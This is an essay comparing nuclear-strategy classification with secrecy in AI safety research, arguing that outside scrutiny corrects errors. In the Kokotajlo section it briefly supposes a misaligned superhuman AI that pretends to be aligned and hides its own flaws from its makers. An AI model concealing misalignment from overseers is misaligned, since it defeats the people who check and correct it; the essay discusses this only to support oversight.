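# Secrecy, information hazards and outside scrutiny in nuclear strategy and AI safety

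## What nuclear strategists and AI safety researchers have kept secret

Nuclear strategy is the study of how a state should build nuclear weapons, make threats with them and, if necessary, use them. In the United States it took shape in the two decades after 1945, mostly in secret. AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including a loss of human control over it. Its researchers publish a great deal, but they withhold some work because they consider it dangerous, commercially valuable or not ready to share. Critics of the nuclear strategists said that secrecy had kept the work from people who could have corrected it. Whether the same is true of AI safety depends on what each field has withheld and from whom.

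### The strategists and their missing data

The best-known strategists worked at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California. RAND began after the Second World War as an Air Force project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes an almost anarchic place where mathematicians, physicists and economists had Air Force funding and access to military secrets but took no direct orders from officers. RAND's analysts asked what the bomb was for, which targets to threaten, and whether any aim could justify the harm of a nuclear war.

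Military officers wrote the actual war plans. From 1960 a target planning staff in Nebraska produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which assigned American bombers and missiles to targets in the Soviet Union, China and other communist countries. The weapons laboratories, above all Los Alamos in New Mexico, designed the bombs and supplied the figures on their effects.

RAND's methods came from wartime operational research, in which scientists studied combat records to improve tactics. In the spring of 1941, British aircraft were attacking German submarines with depth charges set to explode at a hundred feet, on the assumption that a submarine would see the aircraft two minutes ahead and dive that far. The attacks damaged few submarines. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues found from the data that the assumption was right on average, but that pilots lost track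 of submarines that had dived that deep. The submarines a pilot could hit were those that saw him late and were still near the surface, so Blackett's group recommended a setting of twenty-five feet. The results were so good that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

RAND analysts in the 1950s had no nuclear combat to study apart from the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, and no war between two nuclear powers. The field's ideas therefore rested largely on deductive reasoning, as the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* puts it. *Politically Unthinkable*, an article on Cold War debates about a Soviet first strike, examines how war plans, force postures and the case for buying new weapons all started from imagined scenarios. Wang's *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy* retells an argument between a senior officer and a 29-year-old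 civilian aide to Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961. The aide ended it by saying, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have," which was fair but gave the aide no more evidence than the general had.

### How classification worked

Classification is a government's legal restriction of information to people who hold a clearance and have a need to know. A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets, and a need to know means that the person's job requires that particular piece of information. The grades of secrecy (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) rise with the damage a leak could do. Both the Manhattan Project's security manual of 1945 and Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009) use these grades. Obama's order also forbids officials to classify anything to conceal error or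 prevent embarrassment, but a person without a clearance cannot check whether officials comply.

Secret information was further divided into compartments, each closed even to most people who held a clearance. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, traces this practice to the civilian scientists who ran American defence research from 1940, though it is usually attributed to the army. The scientists limited each person to the facts his own task required, partly to convince the armed services that professors could keep a secret. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, then applied the rule very strictly, and in at least one instance it delayed the work.

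In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which covered nearly all information about making and using atomic weapons, producing their fuel and generating nuclear power. Most information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it or writes it down. Officials call this "born classified". The rule also covers work that the government neither owns nor paid for. Quist points out that a private citizen could in principle produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

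The government seldom had to go to court over this. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut them and destroyed 3,000 copies already in print. In 1979 another magazine, *The Progressive*, refused to censor an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government won a preliminary injunction against it, then dropped the case when others published much the same information. As late as 2001 the energy secretary ruled that a privately developed laser process for separating isotopes was Restricted Data.

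A revised Act in 1954 loosened some of these restrictions. It added a limited "L" clearance for people in industry alongside the full "Q" clearance. Facts about the weapons' military use, rather than their design, could now move into a second category, Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information stayed secret, but officers with ordinary military clearances could see it. In both Acts, Congress also said that the commission should encourage the spread of scientific information to promote a "free interchange of ideas" and criticism. Congress had therefore foreseen the problem that critics would raise, but it left the commission to decide how much criticism was safe.

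Secrecy spread well beyond bomb design. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that presses for the release of government records, bland statements about strategy in internal targeting papers may be marked Top Secret, even where American leaders have said similar things in public.

### The critics' charge

The simplest charge against secrecy was that the people best placed to find the errors could not see the work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, made this charge as an insider. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953) he complained of follies that arise when "the facts are too secret for discussion, and thus for thought". One of his examples was that two former leaders of the Manhattan Project, a distinguished scientist and the officer who had been in overall charge, had publicly doubted the official conclusions about the Soviet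 bomb. Few people knew more about making such weapons, but both men had left government work and had no access to the current evidence, and by Oppenheimer's account they were wrong.

Oppenheimer wrote that he would have liked to present the evidence on Soviet weapons but could not, so his readers had to take his word for it. He accepted that some atomic secrets were worth keeping, but asked for the release of rough numbers of weapons, their probable effects and a general estimate of where the Soviet Union stood.

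### What AI safety researchers hold back

Withholding in AI safety takes three main forms. Under infohazard norms, researchers keep an idea private or share it only with a small circle because they judge it an information hazard, or infohazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information. In closed research programmes, an organisation keeps whole lines of work internal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did this in 2018 when it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Under company confidentiality, AI developers withhold technical and commercial information, and they redact passages from the risk reports in which they make their case about how dangerous their models are.

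None of these rests on a law like the Atomic Energy Act. An outsider who has the same idea as a MIRI researcher is free to publish it, whereas a physicist who worked out a bomb design was not. But no statute requires a company or nonprofit to continually review its secrets, as the 1954 Act required the commission to do, and no archive can appeal for their release forty years later. The two systems of secrecy also cover different things. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately because AI developers can be open about some and closed about others.

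### What can be withheld, and what correction needs

A coarser division of secrets, into arguments, methods, results and raw evidence, is more useful for thinking about error. A RAND study of the hydrogen bomb, begun in December 1951, contained all four. It was so secret that some of the physicists who did calculations for it did not know it existed.

The team started with figures from Los Alamos for the bomb's explosive power. They drew circles for the reach of blast, heat and radiation, and laid them over maps of cities, factories and battlefields. They calculated that fifty-five bombs of twenty megatons each (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT) would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill thirty-five million people. From these results Bernard Brodie, the team's strategist, argued that bombing the Soviet homeland could serve no rational purpose, because it would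 bring the same destruction on the United States. He concluded that if anyone was to use such weapons, it should be against armies in the field.

Outsiders need different information to challenge each of these. Brodie's argument was weak on whether a nuclear war could be confined to the battlefield, and anyone could have questioned that without seeing secret numbers. Brodie himself later changed his mind about it twice. A critic who knows the method can rerun it with rough public figures and ask which kinds of damage it leaves out. A bare result is much less useful, because a reader can only believe it or not. The raw evidence matters most when the inputs are wrong, because sound reasoning can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Brodie made his argument in classified briefings and a top-secret lecture, although keeping a bomb's yield secret did not logically require keeping the argument secret.

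Seeing the work is also only the first step in correcting it. Correction requires five things, and for each one the nuclear record includes a case where it was missing or in doubt.

Outside scrutiny first requires access to information, which even a clearance did not guarantee. In 1951 the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy asked how many nuclear weapons the country had and where they were. The defence secretary, George Marshall, refused to tell its members, although they had top-secret clearances and a legal right to ask, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. Scrutiny also requires competence. The same committee argued over whether it could trust the physicists who agreed that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, a question its members were poorly equipped to settle themselves.

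Independent critics do not rely on the people they criticise for money, position or permission. RAND's analysts had plenty of intellectual freedom, but their main customer was the Air Force, whose bombers and missiles they studied. Critics often have to give up the freedom to publish in exchange for access. Alex Wellerstein, who wrote a history of American nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021) that he had not wanted a clearance because he saw no inherent value in knowing something he could not share. Daniel Ellsberg had made the opposite choice as a RAND analyst and drafted plans for general nuclear war. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but he had still not released his nuclear papers, according to Undark.

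The last requirement is uptake, which means that a claim, plan or practice changes in response to criticism. The first SIOP had critics with access and competence, including the army, the navy and George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and the White House science adviser, who thought it far too destructive. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, reports that the head of the planning staff, General Thomas Power, was unimpressed and decided to continue as before. The plan changed only after the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued new instructions, and the next version was still enormously destructive.

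The first four requirements together make up outside scrutiny, the examination of a claim by competent people who do not depend on whoever made it and can publish what they find. Insulation is a state in which errors last longer because the people able to find them cannot see the reasoning or evidence, or are ignored. Secrecy can cause insulation, and so can a general who refuses to listen to critics.

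| | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld: an argument | Brodie's top-secret lecture of 1952 | Reasoning that a researcher keeps back as an infohazard |
| Withheld: a method | The SIOP's rules for matching weapons to targets | Unpublished procedures for testing a model's dangerous abilities |
| Withheld: a result | Fission findings that physicists held back in 1940 | MIRI's internal research results |
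| Withheld: raw evidence | Intelligence on Soviet atomic tests | Data redacted from company risk reports |
| Needed: access | Congress and the stockpile figures, 1951 | Outside readers of a redacted risk report |
| Needed: competence | Kistiakowsky's criticism of the first SIOP | Evaluators able to test the newest models |
| Needed: independence | RAND's Air Force contract | Evaluators who rely on a company for access |
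| Needed: freedom to publish | Ellsberg's nuclear papers | Confidentiality terms for outside reviewers |
| Needed: uptake | General Power's response to the SIOP's critics | Companies' responses to evaluators' criticism |

### A catastrophe cannot serve as the test

Errors in both fields would be hard to correct even if everyone published everything. Blackett could compare his theory with last month's attacks and try again next month. A strategist who says that a certain force will deter an attack can't test the claim this way, and a war would settle the question too late for the lesson to be useful. Decades without nuclear war are consistent with deterrence having worked, but equally consistent with luck or with an adversary who never meant to attack.

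AI safety has the same difficulty with its largest claims. Researchers constantly test existing models, but the most important claim is about more capable systems, in situations where a failure might be impossible to undo. Nobody can run that experiment and then revise the theory. AI researchers are still better off than the strategists were, because models make small mistakes every day in front of millions of users, and some of those mistakes bear on the large ones. The strategists had no small, routine nuclear exchanges to learn from, and weapons tests measured the bombs but gave little evidence of how governments would behave in a crisis.

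In nuclear strategy and AI safety, events cannot reveal a mistake in time, so people have to find it by checking the premises, the arithmetic and the data. A hidden premise therefore does more harm in these fields than in anti-submarine warfare, where the next patrol would have revealed any error in it.

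## The case that secrecy protects mistakes

Hiding a field's reasoning should make its mistakes last longer if people can find them only by checking that reasoning. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) tried to explain how this happens in *The Weapon of Openness*. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He granted that this access also helps a country's adversaries, but thought an open country gains more than it loses in a long peacetime rivalry because it corrects its errors sooner. He limited the claim to technology and had no objection to hiding the positions of submarines. He also warned that researchers like him are biased towards openness because they build their careers by publishing.

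### Disputes that rank decides

Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors from "cherished" ones. Correcting an ordinary error embarrasses nobody powerful, and a secret project may do it perfectly well. Powerful people want to keep a cherished error for reasons of prestige, politics or money, so somebody has to fight to remove it. In open science, a junior researcher with good evidence can appeal through journals and conferences to people outside the director's control. In a secret project there is nobody to appeal to, so the dispute becomes a political contest in technical language, which the stronger side wins. Secrecy obstructs new ideas in the same way, because an inventor whose superiors say no usually gets a hearing by first convincing people outside the organisation.

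Kantrowitz's main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. The system could work only if it could tell real warheads from decoys, and the research on decoys was secret. In the public debate, rival authorities therefore gave conflicting accounts of evidence that nobody else could see. Kantrowitz proposed that the government pay for unclassified research on the underlying science and run it separately from the secret programme. Decoy designs would stay secret, but outsiders could work out whether a clever opponent would always find a way to get missiles past the defence.

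Kantrowitz thought cryptography had already shown the value of such open research. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to it because the agency worried that a handful of mathematicians with no access to its secrets would alert other countries to the weakness of their codes. Kantrowitz pointed out that if other countries' secret programmes would miss things that a few people working openly would find, American secret programmes might miss them too. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since the NSA could consistently have believed that it was much better than its rivals.

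Oppenheimer had argued in 1953 that secrecy can also keep disagreement from arising. A senior officer of the Air Defense Command had said, in a serious discussion about defending the continent, that American policy was to protect the bombers and not really the country. The officer's reason was that protecting the country was so big a job that it would interfere with retaliation. Oppenheimer blamed this thinking on secrecy, which left even those who knew the facts with no one to discuss them with. He thought secrecy also silenced people outside government who knew a good deal. No responsible person, he wrote, will offer an opinion where he believes that somebody else knows the truth and he does not. Critics who think this way stay silent without anyone telling them to, and officials can easily mistake their silence for agreement.

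Oppenheimer answered the objection that candour would help the enemy by arguing that anyone who took the trouble to analyse published material could work out the rough size of the American arsenal. Private citizens would not do this, but Soviet intelligence surely would. By this argument, secrecy about the arsenal mainly kept the information from Americans and their allies. He added that it was good for peace if the Soviet Union knew these facts, and very dangerous if it did not.

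### What secrecy did to weapons research

People inside the weapons programme reached some of the same conclusions. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported on secrecy in military research. Its members included Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. The task force said that the classification system needed "major surgery" and that the Pentagon would benefit from classifying perhaps 90 percent less scientific and technical information. It guessed that even tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and it advised against relying on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital. It also thought that classification was sometimes better at keeping information from friends than from enemies.

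The task force's evidence came from fields that the government opened up. The American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after officials decided in 1946 to release wartime research. Work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after a similar decision in the mid-1950s. The task force doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret. These are not controlled comparisons, and all three fields also had large commercial markets, but the examples suggest that secrecy slows research.

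Secrecy also affected who did the work. Secret laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the most able scientists, and the task force thought that isolation and limited accountability to scientific peers made matters worse. One member predicted that American weapons research would become little better than mediocre if this went on for another decade. The task force was especially wary of "special access" programmes, a type of compartment. During the Second World War most of the best scientists worked full time on defence, so even a closed group could contain a good mix of minds. By 1970 most had little connection with military research, so special access shut them out.

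The task force still wanted rigid need-to-know protection for high-level war planning, and said the only reason to declassify it was the interest of historians. Its case for openness rested on the speed of technical progress, and publishing a war plan would not speed up the design of a radar. But a war plan can contain errors of reasoning of the kind Oppenheimer's air defence officer made. The 1970 report is therefore better evidence that secrecy harms research than that it harmed war planning. Some members did want more public debate on wider questions of nuclear policy. They leaned towards complete openness in all matters, and thought discussion of arms control talks and of Safeguard, a missile defence system, would be more realistic if the government released more of its intelligence. The task force as a whole judged complete openness impractical at the time.

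### Self-interest that nobody sees

People also make decisions more carefully when they expect to defend them publicly against outside criticism. Kantrowitz noted that a purely technical decision may determine whether money goes to Ohio or Texas, and that admitting a technical weakness may cost a project its budget. Leaders of a secret project can decide on these grounds and give a technical reason instead. Reagan's executive order on classification banned such abuses, much as Obama's later did, and Kantrowitz read the ban as a convenient list of what officials were tempted to use secrecy for.

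The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired in the 1990s, explained why such abuses are hard to stop. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) treats secrecy as a form of regulation, but one whose extent and content the public cannot know. Carmakers will complain about a bad rule on brakes, but nobody outside can complain about a bad decision to classify a document they have never heard of, so errors about what to keep secret are hard to correct. In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan quoted Senator John Kerry, who had served on a committee that reviewed thousands of classified documents about missing servicemen. Kerry thought that no more than a couple of hundred pages had any current importance, and that officials had often classified the rest to hide "negative political information". The commission still considered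 some secrecy vital, and Moynihan argued that officials cannot protect the important secrets unless they have fewer secrets overall.

Kantrowitz also believed that the harm grows with time. People abuse secrecy when they see colleagues succeed at it and go unpunished, and the habit takes years to spread through an organisation. He used this to explain the obvious counterexample, the success of secret science in the Second World War. The wartime scientific organisations were new, and their recruits would not have tolerated colleagues who used secrecy for personal advancement. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

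*Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a later commentary on the essay, argues that leaders see the gains from secrecy early and clearly, while the damage builds up slowly where few people are looking. An organisation may therefore point to its early successes as a reason to stay secret long after secrecy has begun to harm it.

The claim that secret institutions get worse over time is the weakest part of the argument. Kantrowitz gave few examples and cited hardly any sources, a fault criticized in the commentary. Gregory Lewis replied to the commentary that agencies such as the NSA have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. But the case against secrecy does not depend on this claim. Even if secrecy only makes errors last longer by some constant amount, that may be harm enough in a field where one error could be catastrophic.

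### Listening only to people with clearances

A critic who publishes an excellent objection still needs somebody in government to take it seriously. Daniel Ellsberg thought clearances made this unlikely. In late 1968 he was advising Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government, on the Vietnam War. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints a passage from Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets* with the warning he gave Kissinger.

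Kissinger would soon receive fifteen or twenty clearances higher than top secret. Ellsberg told him that he would first be exhilarated, and then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without the information. After about two weeks of that, he would think everyone without the information was a fool. He would need another two or three years to learn that secret reports are often wrong and can mislead as badly as a newspaper. Until then, whenever an expert without a clearance spoke to him, he would wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said people find this question so tiring to answer that they give up and stop listening. They also have to lie to the expert about what they know, so they come to treat him as someone to manage.

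This is only Ellsberg's recollection of his own speech, and *Who Will Tell the People?*, a review of the memoir in The Nation, questions how well he understands his relations with other people. But he said he had seen the effect in himself as well as in his superiors.

Officials are sometimes right to discount people without clearances. The two Manhattan Project veterans who publicly doubted the Soviet bomb were wrong, by Oppenheimer's account, because they had not seen the evidence. But it is a mistake to discount everything such people say just because they lack a clearance. They need no secret numbers to question an argument like Brodie's about limited war.

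### Mill and Longino on criticism

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of open criticism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who silence a correct opinion lose the chance to give up an error, and that people who silence a wrong one lose a reason to understand why their own view is right. He also argued that we are justified in acting on a belief only if others have been free to refute it and have failed. A secret plan may be sound, but its makers have less reason to be confident in it than if hostile critics had examined it. Mill did not think an insider playing devil's advocate could replace such critics, because he wanted people to hear objections from those who actually believed them.

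The philosopher Helen Longino turned this into a set of conditions for a whole community. Evidence supports a theory only with the help of background assumptions, and people who share an assumption seldom notice it. Lee and Schunn explain that Longino therefore looked for objectivity in a community's procedures rather than in the character of individual scientists. Rolin (2021) lists the four norms from Longino's book *The Fate of Knowledge*: publicly recognised venues for criticism, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and "tempered equality of intellectual authority". Under the last norm, expertise may give a person's view more weight, but rank and power may not.

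Classified nuclear strategy did badly on most of Longino's norms. Its analysts argued hard in briefings and internal reports, but these were closed to the public. Whether criticism was taken up depended on the customer. Analysts inside a programme could share standards of evidence, but an outside critic could not use them to challenge a figure he was not allowed to see. The clearance system also gave people authority based on what they were permitted to read, which has little to do with how well they reason. The norms are ideals, and open sciences fall short of them too. They explain why a secret community of clever and honest people can keep a shared error for a long time, but they don't prove that it will.

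### How much an extra reader helps

Suppose that a plan contains one flaw and that each reader independently has a 5% chance of spotting it. The probability that *n* readers all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, so the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23% for five readers and 99% for a hundred.

Real readers are not independent. Suppose they all trained in the same place, and half of all flaws lie in assumptions their training taught them never to question. No reader ever spots those flaws. Suppose also that each reader spots any other flaw 10% of the time, so a single reader still finds 5% of flaws overall. The group's chance of finding a flaw is now ½ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). Five readers do almost as well as before, at 20%, but a hundred find the flaw only half the time, and adding more people with the same training will never improve on that. If twenty outsiders without the blind spot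 join the hundred, each with the original 5% chance, the figure rises to 82%.

A loyal reader may notice a flaw and keep quiet. If each reader has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, but only one in five of those who notice it will report it, the chance that a given reader reports it is 1%.

| Readers | Independent | Shared blind spot | Only one in five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
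| 20 | 64% | 44% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 50% | over 99% |

In a large enough group, someone may report a mistake despite their loyalty, but nobody will notice a mistake that falls in a blind spot they all share. A secret programme tends to suffer from both loyalty and shared blind spots, because it is small, picks its members for similar training and reliability, and controls their careers.

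The percentages are invented, and in some ways they overstate the benefits of openness. Publishing a plan does not guarantee that a hundred competent people will read it. Outsiders share blind spots too, especially if they have all read the same books. A hundred readers will also send in many mistaken objections, which somebody has to sort through.

Insiders can also gain some independence. Ellsberg also suggested to Kissinger that the new administration put the same questions about Vietnam to several agencies and make them answer separately, with no time to agree on a common line. By Ellsberg's account, the optimists' estimates implied that pacifying the contested population would take 8.3 years, and the pessimists' implied 13.4. With the other agencies' answers beside theirs, the military commanders conceded that the enemy could replace its losses indefinitely, which undermined the strategy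 of wearing it down. Everyone involved had a clearance. The exercise worked because the agencies had different bosses and budgets and were kept from coordinating.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AI projects

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, applied this reasoning to AI in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that the public typically heard of a new capability three to nine months after it first existed inside a company. He expected the leaders of a company that built AGI to hide it for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

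Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and some White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one could leak. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned superhuman system that this small group believed was aligned. Its members would be motivated to think they had not taken huge risks, and the system might be pretending to be aligned.

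The nuclear strategists had no equivalent of that last problem, because a war plan can't actively conceal its own flaws. Kokotajlo argued that some alignment failures would lead an AI system to hide them, and that once AI was more capable than its makers, a single such failure could be catastrophic. If he is right, the flaw is harder to see, and secrecy leaves fewer people looking for it. If each reader has a 0.1% chance of spotting it, thirty independent readers have about a 3% chance of finding it, while ten thousand would almost certainly find it.

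Kokotajlo wanted companies to give 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to their internal models. He also wanted companies to publish their best internal test scores and a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough. Employees would be free to criticise the safety case in public without permission. He estimated that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. Companies would keep the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, secret so that terrorists could not use them.

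Kokotajlo once thought that openness would set off a race, which a reckless developer might win. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would learn of an American project anyway. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In the comments, one reader objected that American companies do not spy on each other as well as Soviet intelligence spied on Los Alamos, so the measures could speed up competitors considerably. This seems the most serious objection, but it applies much more to the test scores and model access than to the safety case, because an argument that a system is safe gives a rival little help in building one.

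A small piece of evidence for his view comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a METR researcher describes preparing a report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. For months, confidentiality terms meant that only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. When the group could finally talk to more people, "a whole host of new considerations and framings naturally cropped up". The researcher does not say whether any of them changed the report's conclusions, but they were new to experts who had already spent months on the material.

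The AI Futures Project has since gone further with Plan A, released in July 2026, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan rests on a deal between the United States and China. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the data centres that train the most advanced models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques under the deal. The METR researcher would welcome this but expects to have to settle for less, because publishing this information would eliminate very valuable company secrets and much of America's lead over China.

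### Private firms that work in secret

Companies routinely develop products in secret, and many do it very well. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* raises this as an objection to Kantrowitz, whose argument seems to imply that such companies should fail as secret government projects do.

Kantrowitz's essay gives a partial answer. He was suspicious of operations that escape both public scrutiny and "free marketplace control", and a private firm escapes only the first. It can design a product in secret, but customers can then compare the product with others, and competitors can buy a copy and take it apart. If the directors hold on to an error, the firm loses money and may eventually close. The many firms that fail this way attract less notice than the survivors, so secret development looks more successful than it is. A peacetime weapons programme, by contrast, has one customer and may never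 face a real test.

Firms also tend to hide what least needs outside criticism. The Defense Science Board task force thought that secrecy was most useful close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, which it compared to the information that industry treats as proprietary. A company loses little by keeping its manufacturing process secret if the science behind it has already been debated openly, as the science of transistors had been.

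AI companies get only part of this protection. Customers find out whether a model writes good code and whether it annoys them, and some of the failures they find will bear on safety. But they cannot test whether a much more capable successor would deceive its makers, so a company with a bad argument about that successor can keep selling the current model at a profit.

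## The case for withholding dangerous knowledge

A hundred outside readers will probably find more of a plan's mistakes than five insiders, but one of the hundred may want to use the plan to hurt people. Kantrowitz accepted that risk because he thought an open country gained more from openness than its enemies did. Advocates of withholding doubt that this holds for every kind of knowledge. Their best-known example is nuclear fission research, parts of which physicists kept out of journals while Germany was trying to build a reactor.

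### Harm from true information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" and, in *Information Hazards* (2011), limited it to true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. An explainer written for the research group Convergence Analysis points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. It also advises against applying the label to a whole field, such as biology, without a specific reason to expect harm.

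Bostrom listed many types of information hazard, and a school exam can illustrate the three that matter most here. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the answer sheet for tomorrow's exam. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. A pupil who hears that somebody once wrote notes on the inside of a water-bottle label can work out how to do the same. An attention hazard can come from pointing out information that everyone already has. If few pupils have noticed the answers at the back of their textbook, a teacher who tells the class not to look there alerts the others.

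Bostrom's examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which is a data hazard, and the thought of making a bomb from fission, which was an idea hazard because a capable physicist could start from the thought alone. The type of hazard affects how much criticism secrecy prevents. An author can often remove dangerous data and still publish the argument, as Brodie might have done with the hydrogen bomb. If the idea itself is dangerous, hiding it also hides what a critic would need to see. With an attention hazard, conspicuous secrecy can cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

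Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can hurt people, but he did not argue for secrecy in general. He said that he would not try to judge how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Anyone drawing conclusions about policy would have to make those judgments first. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may decide that the hidden idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

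### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear secrecy before anyone had discovered fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign from letters, cables and interviews. In 1933 Szilard, who had recently fled to England from the Nazis, wondered whether a neutron could make a nucleus give off two particles, which would set off two more nuclei in a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

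In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If the split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. He raised the need for secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming that it would happen and preparing for it.

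Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a fission group in Paris, that American physicists might decide to stop publishing and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold the Columbia papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority.

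Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Patrick Blackett promised British support. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion but agreed to cooperate. The plan would have preserved much of what critics of secrecy want, because physicists in rival laboratories could still have checked one another's work.

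Joliot refused to delay publication, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He also worried that if his group waited and others published first, it might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and the French doubted that everyone would keep to it or that the manuscripts would stay out of Germany. An American news service had also wrongly reported that physicists in Washington had announced the French discovery. Joliot's last cable read, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now".

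On 22 April 1939 French physicists published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true number is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their own authorities. Weart judged that Szilard's effort to keep such findings secret had "failed disastrously" after coming very close to success.

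Szilard kept pressing for secrecy. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to delay his own paper, which concluded that a reactor would quite possibly work. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were carbon, in the form of graphite, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he withheld it after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

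In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium without seeing its connection to the bomb, drawing protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones among a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks he had imposed censorship on the whole field, with no help from the government and well over a year before the United States entered the war. Bernstein mentions in *Secrets* that two papers on the discovery of plutonium at Berkeley that December did not appear until after the war.

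### Did the silence make a difference?

Weart thought that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. In Weart's account, they could have discovered their mistake from Fermi's figure.

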